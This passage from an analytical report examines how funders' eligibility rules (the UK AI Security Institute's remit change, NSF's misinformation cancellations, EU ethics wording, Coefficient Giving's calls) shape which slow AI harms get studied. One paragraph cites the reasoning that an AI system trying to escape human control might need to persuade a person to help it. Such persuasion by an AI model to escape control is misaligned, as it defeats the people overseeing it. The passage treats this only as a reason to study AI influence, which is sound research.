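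Published rules also cover only part of private funding. Of the 13 funders that Manifund profiled on 1 November, six had neither a general application nor an open call. One of them, the Astralis Foundation, doesn't take unsolicited requests, and another, Macroscopic, accepts emails but doesn't respond to most proposals. A researcher whose work fits such a funder's stated interests may still depend on its staff to notice the work.

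## How do governments decide which AI harms their research money covers?

Private funders set most of their limits in calls for proposals, but governments often set theirs earlier, when a minister or agency head defines a public body's purpose. The body's staff then write calls to match. The United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union (EU) have each limited which AI research they fund, for different reasons. The fraud and chatbot studies are useful test cases here too, though no government has ruled on either.

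### A new name and remit in Britain

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to study the dangers of advanced AI. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said it would explore "all the risks", from social harms like bias and misinformation to the most extreme ones, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse.

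Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies data and AI, had already objected when the government announced the change. He told The Independent he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the scope of its own institute. He said the government had previously committed to tackling a range of harms to people and society through that institute, and that it was unclear whether it still had a plan for them.

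Kyle answered this in his letter by saying that his department was dealing with bias through other work. He cited the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of solutions to bias and discrimination, and the department's programme on AI assurance, which aims to ensure that organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly. If those programmes cover the necessary research, the subject has only moved to another office. But neither description includes following a population for years to see how the effects of biased decisions build up. For an accumulating harm, researchers may need to do that before anyone knows which remedy to develop.

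Kyle also maintained that little had changed. In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament on the day of the letter, Kyle (2025) said the new name reflected priorities that the institute's staff had "always focussed on". That is hard to reconcile with Sunak's description. But a prime minister's promise doesn't show how much work on bias the staff did, and if they did little, the renaming mostly withdrew the promise.

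The change favored the fraud study, because Kyle named fraud as a priority and launched a criminal misuse team to research crime with the Home Office, the interior ministry. A pensioner who loses her savings to a cloned voice and a jobseeker rejected by a biased program have both suffered near-term harms, but only the first counts as a security matter. The British division therefore falls within near-term harms, unlike Coefficient Giving's, which separates present harms from catastrophe.

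### What the institute's grants covered

The institute's first grant programme opened in 2024, before the renaming, and had a broad scope. It covered systemic safety, meaning how well society can withstand the risks of AI. The UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* named deepfakes, misinformation and cyber-attacks among those risks. The institute ran the programme with two public research funders and aimed to support about 20 projects from universities, companies or civil society, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic Safety Grants*.

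*Examples of systemic AI safety projects*, a guide for applicants, invited work on "ongoing and anticipated risks" to society's systems. One suggested question was how insurers could better price both ongoing harms to particular communities and rare, massive catastrophes. Others concerned trust in democratic processes, possible harm to education, and AI that reinforces social biases in the emergency services. Applicants could study present harms, catastrophic risk or both, and the guide welcomed problems that weren't on its list.

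Eligibility under the 2024 call depended on a project's method. The call excluded research on making a model's answers more factual but covered research on helping people trust legitimate content despite unreliable AI. The guide also focused on the next two to five years, with less emphasis on highly advanced capabilities that might take much longer to develop. This left room for research on intermediate harms. The guide's sample proposal, which closely resembled the chatbot study, was for research on how to classify and monitor people's reliance on AI for legal and medical information. It cited the lack of standard measures of such use.

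The Challenge Fund followed on 5 March 2025, nine days after Kyle's letter. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page, applicants had to propose research that "aligns with AISI's remit", so a minister's description of the institute became an eligibility rule for outside researchers. A team studying whether dispatch software sends ambulances more slowly to poor districts could have taken its subject almost directly from the 2024 guide. In 2025 the same team would have had a better chance if it described the problem as a failure of critical infrastructure. The fund said it would consider other topics relevant to safe and secure AI, but it also wanted research that wouldn't happen without its money.

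The Alignment Project, also launched in 2025, funds research on making advanced AI systems act as people intend. The AI Security Institute runs it with a coalition of governments, companies and charities, which awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in the first round (AI Security Institute, *The Alignment Project*). The 20 systemic safety projects could have received at most £200,000 each, or £4 million in total.

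In the table, "written" marks a verdict that comes from the institute's own description of its priorities. The others are inferences.

| Programme | Subject | Largest grant | Fraud study | Chatbot study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants, 2024 | Society's resilience to AI risks | £200,000 | Possible, as an ongoing harm | Possible, as overreliance |
| Challenge Fund, 2025 | Research within the institute's remit | £200,000 | In (written) | Possible, as emotional dependence |
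| Alignment Project, 2025 | Making AI systems act as intended | £1 million | Out | Probably out |

The largest grant from either of the first two programmes, spread over 2,000 people and five years, would come to £20 per person per year, and the largest from the Alignment Project would come to £100.

All three are closed to applications, according to a copy of the institute's grants page on Granted AI, a website that lists funding opportunities. The institute has said that it is unlikely to repeat the Alignment Project in 2026 but expects to run further academic grant programmes. The scope of those programmes will show whether the institute still funds as broad a range of research as it did in its 2024 call, before it changed its name.

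### What the institute still studies

The institute's own research is broader than its new name suggests. In July 2025 its societal resilience team chose four priorities: overreliance on AI in critical systems, emotional dependence, fraud and crime, and financial instability. The AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted* says the team was also funding work on these priorities through the Challenge Fund. The team planned to study how individual harms "could cascade into systemic crises", which is close to Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis. It was also interested in jobs, education and the flow of information.

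The team selected risks that could cause serious harm and that it could feasibly track and reduce. The severity condition suits security research, while the feasibility condition favours harms that somebody can already measure. The chatbot study still doesn't fit neatly under any of the priorities. Emotional dependence covers attachment to AI and manipulation by it, and critical overreliance covers infrastructure such as energy grids. A person could lose the ability to write a difficult message without being emotionally attached to a chatbot or endangering infrastructure.

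The AI Security Institute also continued to study persuasion. In September 2025, seven months after its renaming, it published a study of whether chatbots inform or misinform voters. Its staff have also followed people's use of AI companions over time. In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research with nearly 100,000 participants, Gausen justified this work partly by its connection to more severe dangers. Gausen's reasoning was that an AI system trying to escape human control might need a person's help, so its ability to influence people could contribute to many other risks.

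This is a sensible reason to study influence, and it shows how a slow social harm can fit within a security remit. But it may affect which questions researchers ask. Loss of control is a reason to study whether a chatbot can get people to do something, whereas concern for the people themselves requires knowing what years of use do to users' judgement and relationships. Gausen's team has done some work on the effects on users, so justifying the research on security grounds hasn't ruled out such work.

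The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives a clearer boundary. The institute looks for social effects that are "closely coupled with capability progress" and excludes broader changes to the economy or the environment. An escalating harm passes this test almost by definition if its incidents get worse as models improve. An accumulating harm might fail it, because the amount added each year can stay the same as models improve, even though the total keeps growing.

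The boundary also affects which AI systems the institute examines. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026), a paper from an organisation that audits AI systems, states that AI safety institutes around the world have no mandate to monitor systems after their release. This is too strong for Britain, where the societal resilience team's task is to monitor how people use frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models). The claim seems fairer for the systems the paper mainly discusses, such as software that scores children's risk of abuse or allocates welfare. Those are often simpler models, and a government can use one for a decade without any advance in frontier AI.

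The British government's latest spending still emphasises security. In October 2026 it set out about £600 million, largely for defence against AI threats to health and security, with the biggest share for biosecurity (Reuters, *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*, 2026). The institute is to receive an extra £120 million (Hürriyet Daily News, *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). Some of that could pay for research on emotional dependence, but the government justified the package by citing the need for resilience to "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats".

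### Misinformation research in the United States

The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds basic research in most sciences, excluded some misinformation research on political grounds. On 18 April 2025 it announced new priorities and began cancelling grants that didn't match them. NSF's *Updates on priorities* (2025) cites a presidential action on free speech from 20 January, the day Donald Trump returned to office. The agency said it would not support research "with the goal of combating" misinformation if the work could be used to infringe Americans' protected speech in a way that advanced "a preferred narrative" on matters of public debate.

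The rule's wording is fairly narrow. It concerns a project's goal and how others might use the results, so a researcher could argue that it allows a study that only measures how many people believe a false claim. The agency's description of its cancellations is much broader. It lists "misinformation/disinformation" as a type of award the agency had ended, alongside diversity programmes and environmental justice, without mentioning goals or uses. An applicant whose colleagues had lost grants would probably pay more attention to this list than to the rule's exact wording.

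The fraud study should pass, since a scammer pretending to be someone's grandson isn't taking part in public debate. A study of whether chatbots gradually give people false beliefs about politics would be much more likely to fail, even though such an effect could be a serious accumulating harm. Britain's security institute studied chatbots and voters that same year.

NSF enforced its priorities on new proposals through an existing procedure called Return Without Review. Its leaders had told staff to screen all new proposals for topics that might not fit those priorities, according to Education Week (2025). Funders normally apply eligibility rules before scoring, but NSF could apply this one at any point up to its final decision. Some researchers therefore received written reviews of proposals that the agency had officially returned without review. NSF said it had no list of forbidden words,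 so applicants had to guess what staff would object to.

NSF sent termination notices for existing grants and refused to consider appeals, reasoning that it hadn't accused anyone of wrongdoing, so there was nothing to dispute. Zimmer and Miller (2025) reported in the New York Times that a spokesman wouldn't say how many awards the agency had ended. The best count of the first wave is around 430 cancelled grants worth about $328 million, based on a spreadsheet that the news outlet Nextgov/FCW obtained, according to ThreatBeat's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education*.

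Nearly two dozen of these cancelled grants, or about 5%, dealt with disinformation, election security, the protection of computer-controlled machinery, or a cybersecurity scholarship programme. Disinformation alone would be a smaller share, and only part of that research concerns AI, though the cancelled grants also included some on detecting deepfakes. The figures are therefore a poor measure of how much research on AI harms the country lost, but the cancellations are good evidence that a funder's priorities can cause such losses. When a funder turns down a new proposal, nobody knows whether it would have won a grant under a different rule, but these projects already had grants, and NSF ended them because of its priorities.

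Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, disputed NSF's authority for the change. She said the NSF director's suggestion that it followed priorities set by Congress "could not be further from the truth" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren's Statement on NSF Terminating Awards*, 2025).

On 23 June 2025, a federal court in California ordered NSF to reinstate grants led by University of California researchers that the agency had ended by form letter. NSF restored 114 awards but kept their original end dates, so researchers who needed to make up lost time had to ask for an extension. The order was preliminary and didn't strike down the policy on misinformation, which was still in NSF's guidance of 30 July 2025. Later court decisions may have changed this.

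In June 2025 the US Commerce Department also dropped "safety" from the name of the British institute's US counterpart, turning the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It made the centre industry's main contact in government for testing AI, and told it to focus its national security evaluations on demonstrable risks such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. This remit mostly guides the centre's own testing, so it limits outside researchers less than NSF's rules do. "Demonstrable" is still a difficult standard for accumulating harms to meet, because they may be impossible to demonstrate until someone has measured them for years.

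### Counting mentions of ethics in Europe

The EU's AI funding calls may leave less room for research on harm than its description of its approach as trustworthy and centred on people suggests. Only 30.3% of AI-related calls from 2007 to 2020 mentioned trustworthiness, privacy or ethics, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *How Public Money is Shaping the Future Direction of AI*, a study of EU research funding carried out by the auditing organisation Eticas. The EU invested about €10 billion in AI through its research programmes from 2014 to 2020, according to The Living Library's *How public money is shaping the future of AI*.

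Galdon Clavell and Magaard repeat the finding as "less than a third" and present it as evidence that the EU's funding conditions don't reflect its ambitions. Galdon Clavell wrote the earlier study too, so their 2026 paper doesn't independently confirm it. The figure is also old. The EU's expert group published its ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI in 2019, near the end of the period the figure covers, so part of the low share may reflect the vocabulary of the time.

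Mentioning ethics has become close to standard under Horizon Europe, the research programme that began in 2021. Two of its calls, reproduced by Ideal-ist, a network that advises applicants, use almost the same sentence to ask projects to help AI and robotics "meet the requirements of Trustworthy AI". According to ALLAI's *Horizon Europe*, virtually all of the programme's AI calls require projects to follow the guidelines. ALLAI sells advice on following them, so it has an interest in the requirement seeming universal. But if its claim is even roughly right, a new count could come out near 100% without any additional studies of harm.

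A mention shows that officials raised the subject with applicants, and perhaps that applicants had to write about it, but not that anyone studied a harm. A team building a warehouse robot can satisfy the standard sentence by making the robot safe and respecting workers' privacy. Those steps are worthwhile, but they won't reveal how ten years of working beside robots affects people's skills. Even the word "trustworthy" in a call's title is weak evidence of such research. The €221.8 million that the EU offered for "trustworthy" AI and data services in January 2026 also covers robotics, quantum technologies, photonics and virtual worlds, according to EEAS's *UK businesses and academia eligible for new EU funding on AI*.

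The lack of any mention of ethics in a call is also weak evidence, because its projects could still face questions about ethics. The European AI & Society Fund acknowledges that EU research programmes put projects through a rigorous ethics review. The fund's more serious complaint is that the EU treats these subjects as separate areas of study instead of including them throughout its calls.

Separate treatment may be better for research on accumulating harms. Suppose the EU issues 100 AI calls and adds a sentence on ethics to each. The share rises to 100%, but the chatbot team still has nowhere to apply. If the EU instead devotes one call to AI's long-term effects on people, the team has a call that fits, even though the share might be only 1%. The EU has issued calls of roughly this kind. CORDIS, the EU's research database, lists a 2024 call for policies to strengthen Europe's preparedness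 and resilience as AI develops.

The amount of money would be a better measure than the number of mentions, but Warso and Keser point out in *From frameworks to factories* that AI spending isn't labelled consistently across the EU. Official priorities have also changed since the 2007–2020 calls. *The EU spends billions on AI, but can anyone track the money?*, published in 2026 by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argues that competitiveness and sovereignty have replaced the earlier emphasis on ethics and fundamental rights. If so, the calls may still contain the standard sentence after the commitment behind it has weakened.

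### How each kind of line affects slow harms

A security test favours harms that already look like threats. Voice-cloning fraud has criminals and victims, and if the typical loss rises each year, the case for studying it gets stronger without any effort from researchers. By contrast, someone usually has to connect an accumulating harm to a severe outcome first, as Gausen did for influence over people. Researchers who want to find out whether such a harm is serious therefore have to argue that it is before they can get the money to check.

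Political acceptability has little to do with how severe a harm is or how fast it grows. A government can exclude a subject on political grounds even if a security agency would consider it urgent, and a new government can reverse the decision. Reversals do the most damage to long studies. In the accumulating example, the stock passes 100 in year 14, and any 14-year period includes at least three US presidential elections. If one administration stops an annual survey and the next restarts it, researchers can't go back and ask people what they believed in the missing years. Research on fraud is less vulnerable because banks and the police record losses whether or not a science agency funds a study.

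Dividing subjects among departments is the mildest of these approaches, because it assumes that each harm belongs to some department. But accumulating harms often spread across departments. Suppose a harm grows by 10 units a year, five departments each see 2 of those units, and each department starts a research programme only when it sees more than 5 in a year. None of them would ever start one. Britain's 2024 call invited proposals for tools to monitor AI's effects across different parts of society, which could help combine what departments see separately. Some of the 20 projects may do this, but the programme is now closed to new applicants.

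## How can a rule about topics change what an organisation studies?

A funder's eligibility rule limits what its own staff will consider. A university department or a charity can still study whatever it likes if it finds the money elsewhere. The rule therefore changes what gets studied only when somebody outside the funder reacts to it. For example, a researcher might drop an idea, or a director might hire an economist instead of a psychologist. People rarely announce such decisions, so it helps to work out what evidence each would leave behind.

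### Why organisations adapt to their funders

Sociologists explain these reactions through resource dependence. *The External Control of Organizations* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1978) examined how outside constraints affect organisations, with case studies of Israeli managers and American defence contractors. Those who control something an organisation needs, such as money, have some control over the organisation. How much they have depends partly on how concentrated the resource is and how easily the organisation could get it elsewhere.

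Two hypothetical institutes each spend £1 million a year. One gets £800,000 from a single funder, and the other gets £100,000 from each of ten. If one funder stops paying for work on elections, the first institute may have to drop the subject or close, while the second can probably carry on. But having ten funders protects the second institute only if those funders have different priorities. If all ten adopted the same rule, it would be in more trouble than the first, because the rule would affect all of its funding rather than 80%.

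An organisation deals with many others, each with its own agenda. Wry and colleagues (2013), in *More than a Metaphor*, consider this perhaps the theory's most distinctive insight and say management researchers have mostly neglected it. An institute that takes money from both a catastrophic-risk funder and a present-harms funder has to satisfy both, and the easiest way may be to give each its own department.

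It is hard to say how much AI research organisations depend on any one funder. In *Democratising Risk*, a critique of research on existential risk, Cremer and Kemp (2021) counted $196 million in Open Philanthropy grants up to December 2021 for potential risks from AI, not all of them existential. They also noted that the same funder had paid $55 million to establish one American research centre, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. An organisation that one donor sets up depends heavily on that donor at first, but the totals don't show how much other money it or any other grantee had.

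Organisations that depend on a funder don't always meet its demands. *Resource Dependence Theory Part II, Managing*, a set of lecture notes, describes Pfeffer and Salancik's strategies for avoiding those demands, most of which involve guile. For example, an organisation can restrict what the funder learns, or use one funder's demands to avoid meeting another's. A grant from a funder with a narrow rule is therefore weak evidence that the recipient's research became narrower.

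### Dropping an idea or describing it differently

The simplest reaction is not to apply, which leaves the funder with no record of the decision. *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) includes a study by co-author Joanna Kempner that gives some idea of how this happens. In 2002 and 2003, Kempner's team interviewed 41 researchers at prestigious American universities about work they avoided because it seemed taboo or too contentious. Formal restrictions explained only some of this avoidance. More often, the researchers described unwritten rules they had learned when someone attacked their own work or a colleague's. Some alcohol researchers wanted to run trials teaching alcoholics to drink in moderation, but thought political opposition made the subject untouchable.

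Kempner chose the fields to capture a range of experiences, so the interviews can't show how common avoidance is. The pressure also came largely from activists rather than funders. The study is still useful because it found that private decisions changed research agendas.

The equivalent for AI would be to interview a random sample of researchers about projects they had abandoned, and to ask why they abandoned them before mentioning funders. A rule change would provide another test. If a funder widened its call and proposals on slow harms tripled within a month, many teams probably already had the ideas. A rise two years later would more likely mean that the money had attracted new people.

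A team can also keep its study and describe it differently, which does little damage if the measurements stay the same. The fraud study would produce identical data whether the team called it security research or consumer protection. But a new description can bring new obligations. Suppose a team has 40 minutes a year with each participant and uses them to test how well the person checks 40 claims. If it adds 15 minutes of questions about lost money to satisfy a funder that wants an economic outcome, it has time for only 25 claims, and the random error in each person's score rises by about a quarter.

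To detect this, an outsider would need the team's original plan, its applications to different funders and the questionnaire it used. The applications alone would exaggerate the effect, since researchers routinely adjust an introduction to suit the reader. Comparing the questionnaire with the original plan would show whether the research itself changed.

### Dividing a study, an organisation or a staff

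When no funder will accept a whole study, a team can split it in two and apply for funding for each half separately. The risk is that only one half gets funded. If each application has a 30% chance of success and the decisions are independent, both succeed 9% of the time and exactly one succeeds 42% of the time, so the team is nearly five times as likely to get funding for half the study as for all of it.

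An early draft containing both halves, followed by two applications with overlapping staff, would be good evidence of such a cut. Two related grants alone wouldn't be enough, because teams also divide large questions when nobody has all the necessary skills. If someone later combined the results, the cut may have only added some paperwork.

Organisations can divide themselves in the same way. A director whose funders want different things may give each funder its own team and budget, or register a second charity. Restricted grants encourage this a little, because the recipient has to show that it spent the money on the named project. Board minutes from the months around a grant could show whether funding was the reason for a split. The timing alone wouldn't be enough evidence, because organisations also split for tax or legal reasons, or because two managers can't work together.

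Hiring may matter most in the long run, although each appointment looks minor. Suppose an institute has five people working on catastrophic risk and five on slow social harms, and a catastrophic-risk funder pays for two new posts a year. After three years, eleven people work on catastrophic risk and five on social harms. The social-harms group has fallen from half the staff to 31%, although nobody has left. The larger group will also write more of the next proposals and have more past work to show in them. A researcher could document the change from job advertisements and old staff lists, but would still need to find out whether the director had wanted to hire for both groups.

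### Clauses that reward a single purpose

Coefficient Giving's AI governance call set conditions for applicants as well as topics. The funder discouraged proposals for new organisations with "broad or multifaceted objectives". It acknowledged that many effective organisations pursue several aims, but thought a new one should usually start with a focused mission, become good at it and then expand.

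That advice is sensible for most founders, and it applied equally to organisations devoted entirely to catastrophe. But it is a problem for a founder who wants to study how a small harm could lead to a collapse, because such a project has to be broad. Coefficient would consider creating a new entity for a focused project with well-defined goals, so the founder would have had a better chance by proposing an organisation that studied only half of the question.

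When established organisations sought general support, Coefficient set a higher bar than for project grants and expected the recipient's plans to "closely align with its own previous successful work". It expected applicants with different plans to ask for a project grant. This condition doesn't mention catastrophe either. A group known for forecasting AI takeovers would have had difficulty getting general support for a new programme on slow harms, and so would a group known for its work on discrimination that wanted to start working on catastrophic risk. The condition therefore helps to keep the two kinds of work separate, whatever first separated them.

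Project grants were easier to get, but the call favoured proposals that made clear which questions they would answer and gave examples of nearby questions they would leave out. A team could submit several applications but had to justify each one independently of the others.

Other parts of the call discouraged splitting a study. One project could cover several subject areas, and Coefficient welcomed research on connections between AI governance and other fields. Its examples included a database of AI incidents, which could record small harms as well as large ones. First grants typically ran from $200,000 to $2 million a year, and Coefficient thought other funders should ideally handle anything smaller. A team that split a $300,000-a-year study into equal halves would have had two projects below $200,000.

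Coefficient's health call encouraged new organisations much more strongly. Mousa was particularly interested in starting them and welcomed people who hadn't worked on the future of AI before. Grants to found an organisation would typically be renewable, unlike grants for a single piece of work. That gave anyone planning a long study a reason to found an organisation around it. But the call covered only outcomes short of catastrophe, so the organisation would have started with its subject limited to them.

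### One study under several rules

An invented proposal shows how these conditions might combine. A team wants to spend three years finding out whether daily reliance on AI assistants weakens people's ability to check claims, and whether that would weaken elections over a decade. Each year, the team would ask 3,000 adults to check 40 claims using an ordinary search engine but no AI assistant. The team would then use the results to model future elections.

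Under the governance call, a proposal for the tests alone would probably have failed, since a decline in checking skills has no obvious major relevance to global catastrophe. The election model had a better chance as an analysis of threats, because the team could argue that voters who can't recognise false claims will choose governments that manage dangerous AI badly. But the team could make that argument without testing 3,000 people, by assuming that checking skills fall by 5%, 10% or 20% and calculating the consequences.

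The health call would have turned the study in the opposite direction. Money lost to false investment offers would have counted as a health or economic outcome for individuals, but elections and skill at checking would not. The team could therefore have asked whether people who rely on assistants lose more money to such offers, and whether a training course would help.

The table extends the exercise to other funders. Every entry is an inference from published conditions, and several of the programmes have closed.

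| Funder | What it could take | The question it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI governance | The election half | Could worse judgement among voters make an AI catastrophe more likely? |
| Coefficient Giving, health and wellbeing | The checking half, with a new outcome | Do people who rely on assistants lose more money to false offers? |
| Humanity AI | The checking half, if teachers and students lead it | Do students who rely on assistants become worse at checking sources? |
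| National Science Foundation | The checking half; its misinformation rule could exclude the other | How does regular use of AI affect reasoning skills? |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | The checking half, perhaps the whole | Does daily reliance gradually weaken people's ability to check claims? |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026 round | Possibly the whole | The original question |

If two funders each took one half of the research, neither would cover the link between falling skills and election results. Suppose the study of checking skills finds that 4% of voters now accept a false claim they would once have caught, and vote differently as a result. In an election with 100,000 voters, that is 4,000 people. If their mistakes are unrelated, about 2,000 switch in each direction and the margin barely changes. If they all rely on the same assistant and it misleads them in the same way, all 4,000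 may switch from one candidate to the other, changing the margin by 8,000 votes.

The average test score could be the same in both cases. A team studying individuals has little reason to record whether people make the same mistakes, and a team modelling elections without its own participants has to guess whether they do. Each team could list the link between individual mistakes and election results among the nearby questions it won't investigate. Under Coefficient's advice to applicants, that might even improve both proposals.

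Frickel and colleagues use the term "undone science" for research that social movements or other civil society groups consider potentially valuable to society but that goes unfunded, unfinished or ignored. The missing link counts as undone science only if such a group asks for it. Groups may be less likely to ask once both halves exist, because together the halves look like a complete research programme.

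In one of their case studies, North American regulators assessed chlorinated chemicals individually and restricted those that proved harmful. Greenpeace and an official US-Canadian advisory body wanted regulators to treat the thousands of such chemicals as one class and industry to develop alternatives. Jeff Howard, who studied the dispute, suggests that gaps of this kind can go unmentioned until someone challenges the dominant approach. Until then, a regulator can restrict more chemicals every year and seem to be making progress.

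The same case study gives a reason not to blame funders for everything. Critics of the regulators argued that testing every chemical and its interactions was impossible, however much money was available. Part of the election question has a similar limit, because three years of tests can't show what happens after ten. A broader rule would let the team study whether people make the same mistakes, but the team would still have to wait ten years to see the long-term results.

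### When money changed an agenda

Research on the American civil rights movement is the best-known test of whether donors redirect the groups they support. In 1986, the sociologists J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert combined newspaper reports of protests with data on funding. According to a set of university slides, *Organizational Issues* (2014), they asked whether professional organisations and outside money had helped start the movement, and whether elite money had then co-opted or channelled it. Co-opting a group means getting it to abandon its aims. Channelling is subtler. Donors support some kinds of group and activity more than others, and the movement shifts towards the kinds they support.

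According to the slides, people mobilised before the outside money arrived, so donors hadn't created the movement. The slides also interpret the funding figures as evidence that radicals' militancy increased donations to moderates. If so, the movement could have shifted towards the moderates even if every organisation kept its programme, because the moderate ones had more to spend. The same could happen in AI research, and counting the organisations that had changed their subject would not detect it.

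Researchers were still arguing about foundations' influence three decades later. In *Foundation Funding of the Environmental Movement*, Jenkins, Carmichael and colleagues (2017) used data on grants to environmental groups from 1961 to 2000 to try to settle a dispute about which movements foundations support and how much they give.

*The Price of Civil Rights* (Francis, 2019) gives unusually detailed evidence of a change inside one organisation. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) had put lynching and mob violence at the top of its agenda, but after 1930 it moved to its campaign against segregated schools. Francis proposes that this happened through "movement capture", in which a private funder uses an organisation's need for money to influence its decisions. By 1925 the NAACP was badly short of funds and had no major donor for its work against lynching.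 The Garland Fund, a foundation, then offered the largest donation the association had ever received, on condition that it worked on education.

To trace the change, Francis read and coded the minutes of 319 board meetings, 11 a year for 29 years, noting when the board discussed violence, education, labour or voting. Francis also compared the NAACP's archive with the foundation's because their accounts of the relationship differed. The foundation's papers included plans for a joint committee that gave the foundation a disproportionate say over how the NAACP used the grant.

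This is much stronger evidence than anything available for an AI organisation, because it covers the years before and after the grant and includes both sides' private letters. But the Garland Fund attached its condition to one large offer to one organisation in financial trouble, which puts more pressure on the recipient than a public call that anyone can ignore. Francis argues that funders have the most influence when an organisation is young or short of money. Many groups working on AI are young, so it would be worth looking at them first.

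### Whether other donors fill the gaps

Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, argued in late 2024 that a funder's limits matter less if its staff pass good proposals to someone else. He was in a public exchange with critics who worried about what Good Ventures would no longer support. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, was Open Philanthropy's main source of money.

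Muehlhauser said that Open Philanthropy often turned down work it thought valuable because another donor suited it better. Its staff advised more than 20 other philanthropists. In the previous year they had helped direct tens of millions of dollars from donors other than Good Ventures towards work on global catastrophic risks. Some of that money went to organisations that Good Ventures had stopped funding. Muehlhauser acknowledged that these donors rejected most individual recommendations, but said that the organisations often got funded in the end.

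One critic replied that Good Ventures still provided about 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced, so most of what Good Ventures refused would go unfunded. Muehlhauser said the figure was wrong, particularly for AI governance, where the critic accepted that it might be substantially lower. The critic was also unsure how many referrals failed and wouldn't have been surprised if 60% had succeeded. A list of referred proposals and their outcomes would be better evidence of how many succeeded than either side's estimate.

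Muehlhauser and the critic disagreed about right-of-centre policy work in particular. Good Ventures had indicated that it wasn't the right funder for some advocacy of this kind. Muehlhauser said that other donors had millions of dollars available for it, but that promising proposals were scarce. The critic thought Open Philanthropy didn't know most of the people who could do the work, partly because of choices it and Good Ventures had made earlier.

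Both explanations predict that a funder will have money to spend and few good applications, so counting applications cannot rule out either one. The critic describes the familiar problem of people not applying, and adds that a funder can mistake the effect of its past decisions for a natural lack of talent. The exchange was about political orientation, so it is only indirect evidence about research on intermediate harms. Donors willing to fund conservative policy work may have no interest in whether chatbots weaken people's judgement.

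Coefficient Giving has kept the practice of referring proposals to other funders. It asked applicants to its governance call for permission to share their materials, and Mousa said that her team might share promising proposals it couldn't support, unless the applicant objected. For the invented election study, a referral could be the best hope of finding a donor for the whole project. But if the team has already split the study and submitted only half, Coefficient can refer only that half.

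### Fear without a rule

Cremer and Kemp's experience suggests that researchers may protect a funder's preferences without knowing what those preferences are. Much of the money for research on existential risk comes from donors associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good. In a post announcing the paper *Democratising Risk*, Cremer wrote that senior scholars had privately warned the pair that researchers who criticised the movement's central figures could lose their funding. Some people who had read the paper tried to stop its publication, largely for this reason. Cremer added that the pair didn't know whether the fears were justified.

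Several funders answered publicly. One said that the criticisms wouldn't count against the authors or their institutions in any decision he made. Another replied that whoever had predicted trouble "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy", and the head of EA Funds expressed interest in funding critiques. A less sympathetic commenter thought the paper tried to cover too much and argued it badly, and suggested that this explained most of the hostility. The commenter also asked whether the threat to funding was real or imagined, and what "tried to prevent" had involved.

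The paper came out despite the pressure, and Cremer and Kemp (2024) republished it as a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*, though they said it had cost them friends and collaborators. Assurances given after publication can't show how a funder would have treated a less prominent critic. But Cremer later said that the people who issued the warnings had offered the pair no convincing evidence for them.

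The senior scholars in this story are important for understanding a rule about topics because they advised younger colleagues to be careful without a written condition or even a hint from a donor. A supervisor who believes that catastrophic-risk donors dislike research on slow harms might likewise discourage a student from a project that the call would have allowed. Rewriting the call wouldn't help that student unless the supervisor noticed the change and believed it.

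### What organisations say about their own choices

Few organisations publicly give funding as the reason they separated or combined research on present and catastrophic harms. This is a serious gap in the case against narrow rules, because the most direct evidence would be an organisation saying that it had divided its work to satisfy a funder.

The University of Cambridge has two centres that study AI, but neither appears to have said that a funder's eligibility rule made it divide its research. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk covers threats to humanity from several sources, including AI. A second donor, a charity called the Leverhulme Trust, gave the grant that established the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which studies AI in particular. The Leverhulme Centre works on both the immediate and the long-term effects of AI, so its separate funding seems to have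 brought the two subjects together.

Some reasons for separating the subjects don't depend on grants. In the exchange with Muehlhauser, one critic argued that a US executive order on AI had made concern about extinction more politically divisive by mixing it with near-term risks. An organisation that accepts this argument might keep the subjects apart even if a donor offered to pay for both. Others may do so because their staff have different training or publish in different journals.

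Directors' silence is poor evidence that funding doesn't matter, though, because few would criticise a funder while waiting for it to renew a grant. The NAACP's leaders objected to the Garland Fund's priorities in letters and meetings, but historians could read the records only much later. Confidential interviews with directors of AI organisations, including organisations that have closed, would be a quicker way to find out whether funding affected their work.

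## What do public grant records show?

Organisations rarely explain how funding shaped their research, but many funders publish the grants they make. These records could reveal a shortage of funding for research on intermediate harms. They can't show that an eligibility rule caused it, because a list of grants looks the same whether the funder turned down good proposals on slow harms or never received any.

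### The main lists

The broadest source is Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants compiled from public records. In August 2026 it covered $2.8 billion going back to 2003, in more than 4,500 grants from over 700 funders to over 1,800 recipients. Some of the data is guesswork, and the database marks it as such. For example, it lists $47 million for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools several donors' money for urgent projects. According to Manifund, individual grants account for only 9% of that, or about $4 million, and most of the rest is a lump estimate.

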